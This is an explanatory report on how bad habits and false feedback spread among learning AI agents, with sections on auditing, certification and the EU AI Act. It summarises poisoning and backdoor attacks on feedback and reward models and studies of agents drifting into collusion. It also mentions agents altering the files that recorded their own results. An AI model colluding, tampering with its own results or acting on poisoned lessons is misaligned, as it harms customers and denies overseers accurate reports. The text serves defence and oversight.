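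## Stopping bad behaviour and false feedback from spreading between agents

Repairing one agent's memory isn't enough if other agents have learned the same bad habit. Suppose one of the shop's agents starts making improper refunds because an earlier improper refund got a high rating. Other agents can pick up the habit by sharing its weights, reading its notes, or seeing that its refunds bring good ratings. Someone may also create the habit on purpose by giving false ratings.

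### Weights, memory and observation

When agents are copies of one policy, a bad lesson spreads to all of them through the next version, so the operator has a chance to catch it at the release gate before that version goes out. If the operator misses it, they have to return to an earlier version and retrain without the data that caused it.

Shared memory spreads a lesson faster. Suppose the shop runs 20 agents that each handle 500 cases a day, and 2% of cases involve glassware. One agent writes a note that glassware claims never need a photograph. In that agent's own memory, the note affects about 10 cases a day. In shared memory it affects 200, and the first comes about seven minutes later on average. Those cases produce more notes. If customers rate the quick refunds highly, the shared memory may soon hold dozens of notes from 20 agents recommending them. These notes all follow from the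 first one, though they look like independent evidence.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) reviewed 16 AI security frameworks and found few established countermeasures against hidden poisoning of shared databases. They identified the threats with help from generative AI and an initial review by one expert, so their list of threats is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often such attacks happen.

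An agent can also copy another without sharing weights or memory if it can see what the other did and how well that worked. Public prices and sales rankings make this possible even between competitors.

### The alignment tipping process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how agents abandon trained behaviour when experience rewards something else, in *Alignment Tipping Process*. In one experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played a three-round game. In each round, every agent chose whether to join a common scheme, which the researchers call collusion. The scheme succeeded if the number of agents who joined reached a threshold, set at 2, 4, 6 or 8. Joining a successful scheme multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2, and joining a failed one multiplied it by 0.8. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and the outcome. The weights stayed fixed during the game,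 so the agents learned only from the history in their prompts.

Before the game, the researchers trained two versions of the model not to collude. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. At a threshold of 4, the collusion rate was 76.8% without this training, 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO.

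The improvement didn't last when collusion was easy. At thresholds of 2 and 4, early successes encouraged more agents to join, and collusion rose over the three rounds. At 6 and 8, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. In one game with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of 4, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two agents that had stayed out at first cited the five successful joiners in their reasoning.

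### Calculating the tipping point

A short calculation shows why the threshold matters so much. Suppose the threshold is 4 and each of the other seven agents colludes independently with probability *p*. An agent that joins succeeds if at least three of the others do. The probability of this is

q = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ − 21p²(1 − p)⁵

If an agent that stays out always keeps its capital unchanged, joining has the higher expected payoff when

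1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1.0

This requires *q* to be above 0.5, which happens when *p* is above about 0.36. Colluding is then profitable on average, and each new colluder makes it more profitable for the others. When *p* is lower, colluding loses money on average, so agents that learn from results should give it up.

The GRPO-trained agents' rate of 35.7% is almost exactly at this tipping point. If agents with that rate chose independently, about 31% of groups would still reach four colluders in a single round, compared with 78% for DPO-trained agents and 98% for agents without the training. A lower starting rate makes a first success less likely, but some groups will still have one.

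Han and colleagues describe the payoffs inconsistently. Their main text gives ×1.0 to agents that stay out, but an appendix and the example prompt give everyone ×1.2 when the scheme succeeds. Under the second description, an agent can benefit from the others' scheme without taking a risk. Joining raises its payoff by 0.2 if exactly three others join, lowers it by 0.2 if fewer do, and makes no difference if more do. Joining therefore raises its expected payoff only when *p* is above about 0.46. The table gives the tipping point for each threshold under both descriptions.

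| Colluders needed | Tipping point if staying out always pays ×1.0 | Tipping point if success pays everyone ×1.2 | Collusion over three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | 46% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | 72% | Fell |
| 8 | 91% | 91% | Fell |

Both columns fit the direction of the results. A larger reward also lowers the tipping point. With a threshold of 6 and a payoff of ×1.0 for staying out, raising the payoff for success from ×1.2 to ×1.8 lowers the tipping point from 64% to 48%. The researchers tried five sets of payoffs at that threshold, and collusion rose among agents without the special training only when success paid ×1.8 and staying out paid ×1.0.

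The calculation assumes that agents know *p*, choose independently and care only about their average payoff in the next round. But eight copies of one model with the same history will often make the same choice, so they succeed or fail together more often than the formula implies. The calculation also leaves out later punishment, which would make colluding less attractive.

### How far the experiment carries over

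The game had only eight identical small agents, seven hand-written settings and three rounds. Every agent could see everything, and no customer or regulator could respond. In the example prompt, agents choose between "invest" and "keep money", no rule forbids investing, and the agents are told to maximise their final capital. So the experiment shows that visible rewards can override a trained preference, but not that agents will break a rule they know about, or that larger models from different companies would behave the same way.

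The game also can't separate the effect of imitation from that of an agent's own experience, because each agent saw both. An agent's own experience can be enough to make its behaviour worse. In another of the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO initially used a coding tool on 57.3% of hard mathematics problems. After five rounds in which it could save money by not using the tool on easy problems, it used the tool on only 17.2% of hard ones, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

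Training was more effective in a bargaining game. Eight agents negotiated over a number, such as a limit on night-time noise, for six rounds. Some were assigned to push it higher and the rest to push it lower. An agent violated its role if its proposal didn't move the number in its side's direction. Violations increased over the rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and for the small model without special training, and they were most common when one side had a single agent. But they stayed consistently low for the small model trained with DPO. This weakens the researchers' general conclusion that current training methods offer limited protection.

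The headline measure for this game is also very strict, because it counts a scenario as a failure if any agent violates its role in any round. With 48 proposals per scenario, a 1% chance of a violation in each would make 38% of scenarios fail. Leaving the number unchanged also counts as a violation, although it may be a reasonable compromise.

### False ratings from ordinary users

An attacker may not need access to a company's systems to teach its model a bad lesson. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's responses. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these ratings, mixed with ordinary feedback.

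When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were false, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the form of the attack, up from 5%. Adding 100 false ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate for false financial news from 34% to 73%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

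The results were much weaker with open questions, which are closer to normal use. The model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary trial with 5,000 false ratings among 10,000, only 16% of responses contained the false content. Insecure code was the exception. With 200 false ratings among 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it contradict its existing knowledge. That would put the shop at risk, because its agent already gives refunds without a photograph.

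Success depended mainly on the number of false ratings and much less on their share of the total. The researchers attribute this to false ratings all pushing in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them. A hundred ratings would be only 1% of the shop's daily cases.

These experiments used small models and simulated users, and tested no defences. The main results come from KTO, a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reported effect was much smaller with DPO, at 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to the effect with KTO.

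An earlier paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), found that a small amount of false feedback can also corrupt the model that computes rewards. The false feedback concerned prompts that contained a secret word. When 0.5% of the preference labels were false, the reward model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5% on these prompts but stayed at about 74% on ordinary ones. A model nearly twice as large did no better.

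Repeated training can then make the damage worse. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied attacks meant to make a model praise or criticise particular names. After three rounds of training on the responses that a poisoned reward model scored highest, the most successful attacks produced the desired praise on at least 95% of test prompts. Producing criticism was harder, and weak poisoning failed. An agent that updates every few hours completes three rounds in less than a day, so the operator should check the reward model as well as each new policy.

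One simple defence is to train less on each batch. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that stopping training early weakened an attack. However, the model also learns less from the honest examples.

### Poisoned rewards in a group of learners

An attacker who can alter rewards can do more than one who only submits ratings. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) shows that when several agents learn from the same logged data, an attacker can change the recorded rewards so that each agent prefers the action the attacker chose for it, whatever the other agents do.

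Attacking the agents together can require much less false data than attacking them separately. In the paper's example, an agent earns 3 for option A and 2 for option B if the other agent picks A, and 1 for A and 0 for B if the other picks B. A always earns 1 more than B, so an attacker who wants both agents to choose A doesn't need to change any data. An attacker who considered each agent alone would see rewards of 3 and 1 for A, and 2 and 0 for B, and would alter some of them unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for this setting in 2022.

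Agents that learn while in use are also vulnerable to tampering. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker between the agents and their environment. In some settings, an attacker who changes only the rewards can't succeed with little tampering, even if they know the environment fully. But an attacker who can also replace the agents' actions can steer any group of no-regret learners, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the attacker would need 100 units over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, a tenth as much per step. The no-regret property that helps to stabilise a group therefore doesn't protect the group from manipulation.

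Liu and Lai's result suggests a practical defence, although they didn't test one. Their agents never find out that someone has replaced an action. If the shop's own software records which action ran, and the trainer uses that record, the attacker can no longer use the more powerful method. Keeping the learner's internal state private may also help. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that attackers who adapted to a single learner's state could succeed in polynomial time, while a simple attack that ignored that state took exponential time.

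The best-tested defence comes from federated reinforcement learning. Each agent trains on its own cases and sends only its proposed weight changes to a server, which combines the proposals into one policy. This method is fragile if the server simply averages the proposals. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) found that, in simulated control tasks, one agent with falsified rewards could degrade a group of three or four. The proportion of malicious agents was critical whatever the size of the group.

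That seems to contradict the finding that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues' attacker tried to make the policy worse in general, so every honest agent's update counteracted it, whereas the false ratings concerned a narrow subject that few honest users had rated. More honest data should therefore protect the shop against general sabotage, but it will protect against a false lesson about glassware only if it includes glassware cases.

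Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a stronger defence on 30 agents, nine of them malicious. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy trained with a rule designed to resist attacks scored 500 without an attack and 101.4 under the researchers' new attack. When they divided the agents into five groups, trained a separate policy in each and chose every action by a vote among the five policies, the score under attack returned to 500. The defence still worked when 40% of the agents were malicious, and it did not reduce performance when all of them were honest.

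The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If all five policies agree before an attack, it covers at most two malicious agents, since two corrupted policies can't outvote three sound ones. With nine malicious agents placed at random, a group of six has only a 9% chance of containing none. Much of the protection must therefore have come from the attack-resistant rule inside each group. When Fang and colleagues used plain averaging inside the groups instead, the vote didn't protect the agents.

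Each policy also learned from only six agents instead of 30. This caused no visible loss, but the standard version of the task has a maximum score of 500, so the test can't show how much performance would drop on a harder task. Ma and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, which is why agents pool their experience. The shop could have five policies vote on whether to refund, ask for a photograph or transfer a case, but it couldn't easily have them vote on the wording of a reply. Running five policies also takes about five times the computation.

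### What containment costs in learning speed

Any barrier that stops a bad lesson from spreading can also delay a good one. The table continues the example of 20 agents that together handle 200 glassware cases a day, with the assumption that learning a sound lesson about glassware takes 100 cases. Its figures are calculated from these invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Time to learn a sound lesson | Effect on a bad lesson |
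| --- | --- | --- |
| One common memory | Half a day | Reaches all 20 agents within minutes |
| A separate memory for each agent | 10 days | Stays with one agent |
| Four groups of five agents | 2 days | Reaches five agents |
| Sharing after a week's delay | 7.5 days | The operator has a week to find it |
| Provenance records | Half a day | Still spreads, but is easier to trace and remove |
| A cap of five ratings per customer | 0.6 days, if it excludes 20% of honest ratings | 100 false ratings need at least 20 accounts |
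| Quarantine until a daily test | Up to 1.5 days | Stays out if the test detects it |

*Separate memories* take the most work, because each agent has to make the same discoveries itself. They make most sense when some agents are trusted more than others. An agent that reads customers' messages could keep its own notes, while agents with access to payments read only from a store that people have approved.

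*Delayed sharing* postpones a lesson without reducing the evidence behind it. The delay helps only if it is long enough for any mistake in the lesson to become visible. A week's delay would catch a mistake that customers complain about within days, but not a false claim that takes a month to discover. If other agents are learning quickly, the lesson may also be out of date by the time it is shared.

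*Provenance records* show where a note or rating came from, including the case, the customer, the agent's version and any earlier notes the agent had read. Keeping them hardly slows learning. In the glassware example, they would show that dozens of notes that seem independent all came from one, so the operator can count them as a single piece of evidence and delete them together. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends records that reveal tampering, safe rules for updating memory, and expiry dates for sensitive data. Records can't remove a lesson that has already changed the weights, but they show which data to leave out when retraining.

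*Caps on one source's influence* should set a maximum number of ratings, because a percentage can allow too many. A limit of 1% would have allowed the 100 false ratings that worked among 10,000 honest ones. A cap also discards genuine ratings from customers who order often, so the shop may learn more slowly about what they buy. An attacker can get around a cap by opening more accounts, so it helps to count only ratings tied to paid orders, which cost money to fake.

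*Quarantine* holds back a new note or a suspicious batch of ratings until the operator has tested it on a copy of the agent. This delays good lessons, and the agents lose any that the test wrongly rejects. The shop could reduce these losses by quarantining only lessons that affect money or personal data. The test should also cover each lesson's narrow subject, since the false ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments left general scores almost unchanged.

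None of these measures stops an agent from copying what it sees others do. Hiding the others' results might slow imitation, but an agent that profits from a scheme will still learn from its own reward. An operator that controls the rewards can make the scheme less profitable. In the collusion game with a threshold of 4 and a reward of ×1.0 for staying out, cutting the reward for successful collusion from ×1.2 to ×1.1 raises the tipping point from 36% to 44%, and cutting it to ×1.0 means colluding never earns more than staying out.

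The operator can also freeze some agents in a version that doesn't collude. Freezing three of the eight raises the tipping point for the other five from 36% to 61%. If the operator freezes five, the remaining three can't reach the threshold. But frozen agents learn nothing new, good or bad, until the operator replaces them with a later version.

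## Auditing policies that were learned together

An operator can contain a bad habit more precisely if it knows which agents produce it. When agents have learned together, one agent may have the habit on its own, or the habit may appear only when two agents that have adapted to each other interact. To find out which, an auditor can test *frozen policies*, which are learned policies with learning switched off. Researchers have tested pricing agents most closely in this way, and they still disagree about what the agents learned.

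### Two sellers learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit every price will bring in every situation. Here, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices each, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. When an agent charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit π and arrives in situation *s′*, it updates one of them:

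Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The last term is the value of the best price in the new situation, and δ, here 0.95, is the weight the agent gives to the future. At first the agents choose prices at random. As the share of random choices shrinks towards zero, they increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

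Each product costs 1 to supply, and customers can buy either product or neither. If each seller charges the best price given what the other charges, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. This is the competitive price. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, which maximises their combined profit, each earns 0.338. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

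The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85%, which means a profit of about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition. The profit gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

In a typical setting, the agents' policies took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour or about 19 months at one a minute. Profits began to rise much earlier.

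Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain through reward and punishment, so that a seller who undercuts the other loses more later than it gains at first. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the policies had settled, then forced one agent to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both agents then followed their learned policies again. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

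Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting. Two other results supported this. When the agents gave little weight to the future, and so to later punishment, the profit gain fell as low as 16%. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again, which seems odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

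Evidence from real markets is scarcer, since firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), they found that margins rose in local duopolies after both firms had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, a single adopter should have gained too, so this suggests that the interaction between the two programs mattered. The finding can't show whether the programs punished price cuts, because several other mechanisms would produce the same margins.

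### Doubts about the punishment

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two possible prices so that they could analyse every strategy. They showed that strategies with no scheme of reward and punishment can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. They also found that Q-learning could perform very poorly against a simple alternative, which makes it a strange choice for a firm that wants to collude. They concluded that this algorithm gives no reason for alarm, although they expect that somebody could build a better one that does collude.

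Other critics call the high prices an artefact of how the agents learn. A Q-learning agent updates only the estimate for the price it charged, so it gets no information about what another price would have earned in the same period. Den Boer and colleagues report that John Asker and colleagues found prices became competitive when the agents also took account of the prices they hadn't charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that prices stay high because the agents explore too little, stopping before they have properly tried the alternatives.

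Epivent and Lambin found that a forced price rise sets off the same price war as a cut, which is harder to explain as punishment for undercutting.

### The October 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested these objections together on one large set of frozen policies. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for 2 million periods and then switched learning off. Their collusion index uses prices instead of profits, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78, which confirmed that the agents charge high prices.

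| Test on frozen agents | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Force one agent to cut its price for one period | The rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period | The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Start from each of the 225 possible situations | In 914 pairs, every start led to the same final prices or cycle of prices |
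| Play an opponent that punishes any undercut permanently | 1,577 of 2,048 agents undercut it within four periods |
| Play an agent from a separate training run | The collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the most profitable way to deviate | Profit rose by 17.5% on average |

The response to a price rise confirms what Epivent and Lambin found. It also weakens the argument about small price cuts, because prices overshot after a rise too, falling well below their starting level. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule punishing any departure from an agreed price, up or down, could still sustain collusion in theory.

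Their test of all 225 starting points explains why prices recover. Two frozen agents that remember only the last period always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way. If every possible pair eventually leads to the same prices, the agents will return to those prices whatever disturbs them. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92% of their sessions returned from any starting prices, but they interpreted this differently, as a sign that the agents resume cooperation after a breach.

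When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' tables with random numbers, prices still returned after a disturbance in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained agents. Training also shortened the return from about 14 periods to 5. But since untrained policies pass this test 70% of the time, passing it is weak evidence of a learned strategy. The researchers also wrote punishing policies by hand in the same kind of table, and these worked as intended, so the agents could have learned to punish.

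The strongest evidence against the punishment reading is the last result in the table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a forced one-period price cut is usually unprofitable, as it was in 92% of their pairs. But a seller who planned around its frozen rival's known responses could earn 17.5% more on average than by following its learned policy. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could gain by deviating. The rival's reaction therefore makes a simple cut unprofitable, but a better-planned deviation can still be profitable. Prices stay high because neither agent tries such a deviation once exploration has ended.

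This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their sessions neither agent could improve on its policy in the situations that actually arose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation covered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned policy. That is plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which is enough to value a fixed policy but usually not to find the best one. Differences in training may also contribute. When the new study trained five pairs until their policies settled, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

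When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched agents from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%, and the average price dropped from about 1.78 to 1.53. Coordination fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a disagreement about the price level wasn't the cause. This is good evidence that coordination depends on the two agents having trained together. It is weaker evidence that they don't rely on punishment, because two agents could have learned a way of punishing each other that fails with any other agent. The test against the permanent punisher is limited in a similar way, because the agents had never met such an opponent in training.

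Together, the tests make punishment an unconvincing explanation for the high prices in this market. They cover only one simulated market and only agents that store their estimates in a table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether agents based on neural networks learn to retaliate.

### High prices without threats

Even simpler learners can end up with high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. They fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, then charge whatever price the line predicts will earn the most. Baek and colleagues consider this much closer to common business practice than Q-learning.

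One of their examples shows how such a seller can mislead itself. Suppose there are two sellers with no costs, and each one's sales are

sales = 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. If the rival's price varies around 2/3 independently of the seller's own, the seller's records show sales of about 4/3 − price, and the best price on that line is 2/3. But if the two prices rise and fall together, the records show sales of 1 − 0.5 × price, and the best price on that line is 1. The seller concludes that raising its price loses few sales, because its rival's price rose at the same time.

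Sellers' prices can become correlated even if the sellers experiment independently at first. If both start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, they adjust in the same direction, and Baek and colleagues prove that the resulting correlation persists. In their idealised symmetric case, sellers that start below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price, and sellers that start between those two prices stay where they are. The effect also appeared in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, with different kinds of flats and more realistic demand. These simulations show that the effect could occur there, but not that it explains actual rents.

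*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) finds, more reassuringly, that in a model with similar sellers, prices become competitive if the sellers never reduce their random price changes. These changes give each seller data in which its rival's price isn't moving with its own, and this corrects the mistake. The two results are compatible because Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting after an initial period. Wu and Zeevi also find that when experimentation fades, prices can settle at many levels, depending partly on chance.

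They add that a seller who tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one who ignores them, so sellers have a reason to abandon the simpler method. How quickly real firms would do so is unclear. Permanent experimentation also costs revenue, which gives a firm a reason to stop.

Lee tested sellers run by language models, which adapt through their prompts while their weights stay fixed. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods. The prompts covered the last 20 periods, and each model could leave itself a short plan and a short note. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Markets that mixed models were on average no less collusive than markets with a single model, although the market with four different models was less collusive.

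These models hadn't previously learned together in the market, so the coordination can't depend on a long shared training history. The mixed markets also showed little sign of punishment. Once a market had settled, Gemini, which tended to raise prices, responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. Still, an operator can't assume that agents from different suppliers will compete.

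### An audit in five steps

These methods also work for agents that don't set prices. Suppose the shop's sorting agent has learned to label suspected fraud as "other", and its answering agent has learned to ask for a photograph whenever it sees that label. Nobody designed this arrangement, and it isn't in either agent's instructions. An auditor could find it in five steps, all run on copies of the agents in a closed test environment.

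To **freeze** the agents, the auditor copies everything a rollback would restore, along with the settings for random choice, and then switches off updates and new long-term notes. The auditor can then repeat a test on the same policies, running each case several times as in release testing. A frozen copy can't show how the agents will behave after their next update.

In **replay**, the auditor gives a frozen copy of the agents recorded cases and compares its decisions with the log. Suppose the log shows immediate refunds in 80% of 500 glassware cases, but the copy gives them in only 60%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points, so either the copy is incomplete or the log is wrong. Replay can confirm that the auditor has the right version, but like any test on old logs, it can't show how other agents would have responded to a different decision.

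An auditor can perturb one agent by forcing it to do something unusual, then observe the others. In the shop, the auditor could move the label "other" from known fraud cases to honest ones. If the answering agent then asks honest customers for photographs and pays the false claims, it depends on the label more than on the case itself.

The pricing studies suggest that an auditor should try changes in both directions, vary how long they last, and repeat the test with untrained or random policies for comparison. Even then, a reaction shows only that one agent's behaviour depends on the other's. Calling it punishment requires evidence that it makes deviating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best deviation exactly because there were only 225 situations. This is impossible when the agent is a language model, but an auditor can instead train a new agent to earn as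 much as possible against the frozen one. If the new agent earns more than the one it replaced, a profitable deviation exists, but if it doesn't, it may simply have failed to find one.

The auditor re-matches partners by pairing agents from separate training runs. With five runs of the shop's two agents, there are five original pairs and 20 new ones. If the original pairs satisfy 90% of customers and the new ones only 70%, the agents rely on conventions such as the label, which means nothing to an agent from another run. The operator should then avoid replacing one agent without the other.

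If performance doesn't fall after agents are re-matched, either each agent keeps its behaviour with new partners or any partner can easily adapt to it. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) found that collusion survived re-matching when each pricing agent could see only its own last price, so the result also depends on what the agents can observe. A bigger difficulty is that a live system has only one history. The auditor can train more pairs in a simulator, but this tests the training method, and the agents in use may have learned something else.

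**Restarting learning.** The auditor turns learning back on for the re-matched pairs to see whether the old behaviour returns. When Calvano and colleagues did this, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a somewhat lower profit. Separating partners is therefore a temporary remedy for agents that keep learning, and how long it lasts depends on how often they act. 40,000 periods take about four weeks at one price change a minute and more than four years at one an hour.

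The auditor should repeat this step with random exploration switched on. Wu and Zeevi's results suggest that exploration that never fades could bring prices down, but Calvano and colleagues' agents returned to their original level of collusion when exploration resumed. This test shows whether a remedy can last among the agents tested, but it can't reliably predict the timing in a real market, where rivals and customers also change.

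When the agents belong to competing companies, neither company can carry out these steps alone. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Investigators could then copy and rerun the algorithms, which they can't do with human managers.

None of the five steps shows whether customers are paying too much. In a simulation the competitive price is known, but in a real market the auditor has to estimate it from costs and demand. The auditor should do this even without signs of punishment, because the explanation for high prices mainly affects which remedy will work, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out. For example, a rule against retaliation would have no effect on Baek and colleagues' sellers, which never retaliate.

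### Records an auditor needs

An auditor can carry out these steps only if the operator has recorded the agent's policy, stored data and environment as they changed. Lambert and colleagues explain that a failure is hard to reconstruct because all three shape what the agent does later.

| Record | Contents | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | Weights, memory, prompts, tools and exploration settings, with the times each version was in use | Freezing the agent as it was when the problem occurred |
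| Reward code | The exact code, any model that acted as judge, and the date of every change | Checking whether the reward encouraged the behaviour |
| Data lineage | The cases and ratings that trained each version, including those the trainer discarded | Tracing a habit to its source and retraining without it |
| Interactions | Which version of each agent met which version of another, what each did, and in what order | Telling one agent's habits from a pair's, and choosing partners for re-matching |

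Storing every version of a small model is affordable. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights is about 8 GB, so saving a new version every five hours adds about 1.2 TB a month. A much larger model would need far more storage, so its operator could keep every version for a few weeks and only the important ones after that. When choosing which versions to delete, the operator should allow for harm that is discovered late. If the shop discovers false claims after a month, it needs to be able to restore the version that paid them.

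The record of interactions is the easiest to neglect, because an agent can work without it. It is also incomplete when the other agent belongs to someone else. The shop may see only a customer's account, not which agent or version is using it. The shop can still record the account, the time, the case number and its own agent's version. If the other company does the same, an investigator with access to both sets of records can match them later.

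Raw records don't explain what the operator was trying to achieve. For that, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a standard document in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report has six parts:

1. the system's details and the setting in which it operates;
2. what the designers want to optimise, and why they chose a learning system for it;
3. how the system may affect different groups of people;
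4. how it works technically;
5. how the designers evaluate it;
6. how they will maintain it as they discover new effects.

The report ends with a log of changes. The designers update the report while the system is in use, so that readers can compare what the designers expected with what happened. For the shop, the second part would give the reward formula and the aim, which is fair and quick decisions. The third would include honest customers who have no camera. If refunds later rose among customers with their own claims agents, the shop would add this and any change to the reward to the report.

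At 144 releases a month, nobody could write every log entry by hand. Software can record the routine facts about each version, such as its training data and test results. A person should write an entry whenever the reward, the limits or the purpose changes, and explain why.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents the format as a step towards certification and names trade and commerce regulators among its intended readers. There is still little evidence that the format is useful. Lambert and colleagues describe three example reports, on a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical self-driving car that manages merging traffic. The examples show that people can write these reports, but not that writing them prevents failures or helps anyone find them sooner. A report also contains only what its writers noticed and chose to include, so an auditor needs the underlying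 records to check it.

An operator should store those records independently, where no agent can change them. In experiments reported in *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), some agents altered the files that held their own results.

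## Certifying a system that keeps changing

An audit or certificate describes the versions that the auditor froze. But customers and regulators rely on a certificate for months or years, assuming that the product in use is the one that was tested. For a learning agent, that assumption becomes false at the next update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, aims to decide on the most common type of application to sell a medical device within 90 days. An agent on Cursor's five-hour update cycle would go through 432 versions in that time.

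### Three things to certify

A certifier can approve each version, the process that produces the versions, or an outer limit on what any version can do.

| What the certifier approves | What the approval shows | When it stops being valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each version | This version passed its tests | At the next update |
| The update process | Every version has to pass the same tests before use | When the operator changes the process |
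| An outer limit | Certain actions can't happen, whatever the agent learns | When the limit changes, or the conditions it assumes |

Approving each version gives the best evidence about the agent in use today, but the operator has to wait for the certifier before every update.

To approve a process, the certifier studies how the operator collects data and how it trains, tests and withdraws versions, then checks a sample of releases to see whether the operator follows that process. If seven of a month's 144 releases skipped a test, a certifier who picks 50 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven. But the certifier can't tell from the records whether the tests measure the right things.

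An outer limit, such as a shield that blocks large refunds, needs to be approved only once because learning can't alter it, but it covers only the harms someone thought to list.

Operators can combine the three. The shop could have its refund limit approved once, its release process approved every year, and one version fully tested as a reference. The more serious and irreversible a harm is, the more the operator should rely on the outer limit to prevent it.

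### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Before selling one, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called *conformity assessment*. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so a better example is a system that ranks job applicants and retrains weekly on recruiters' decisions.

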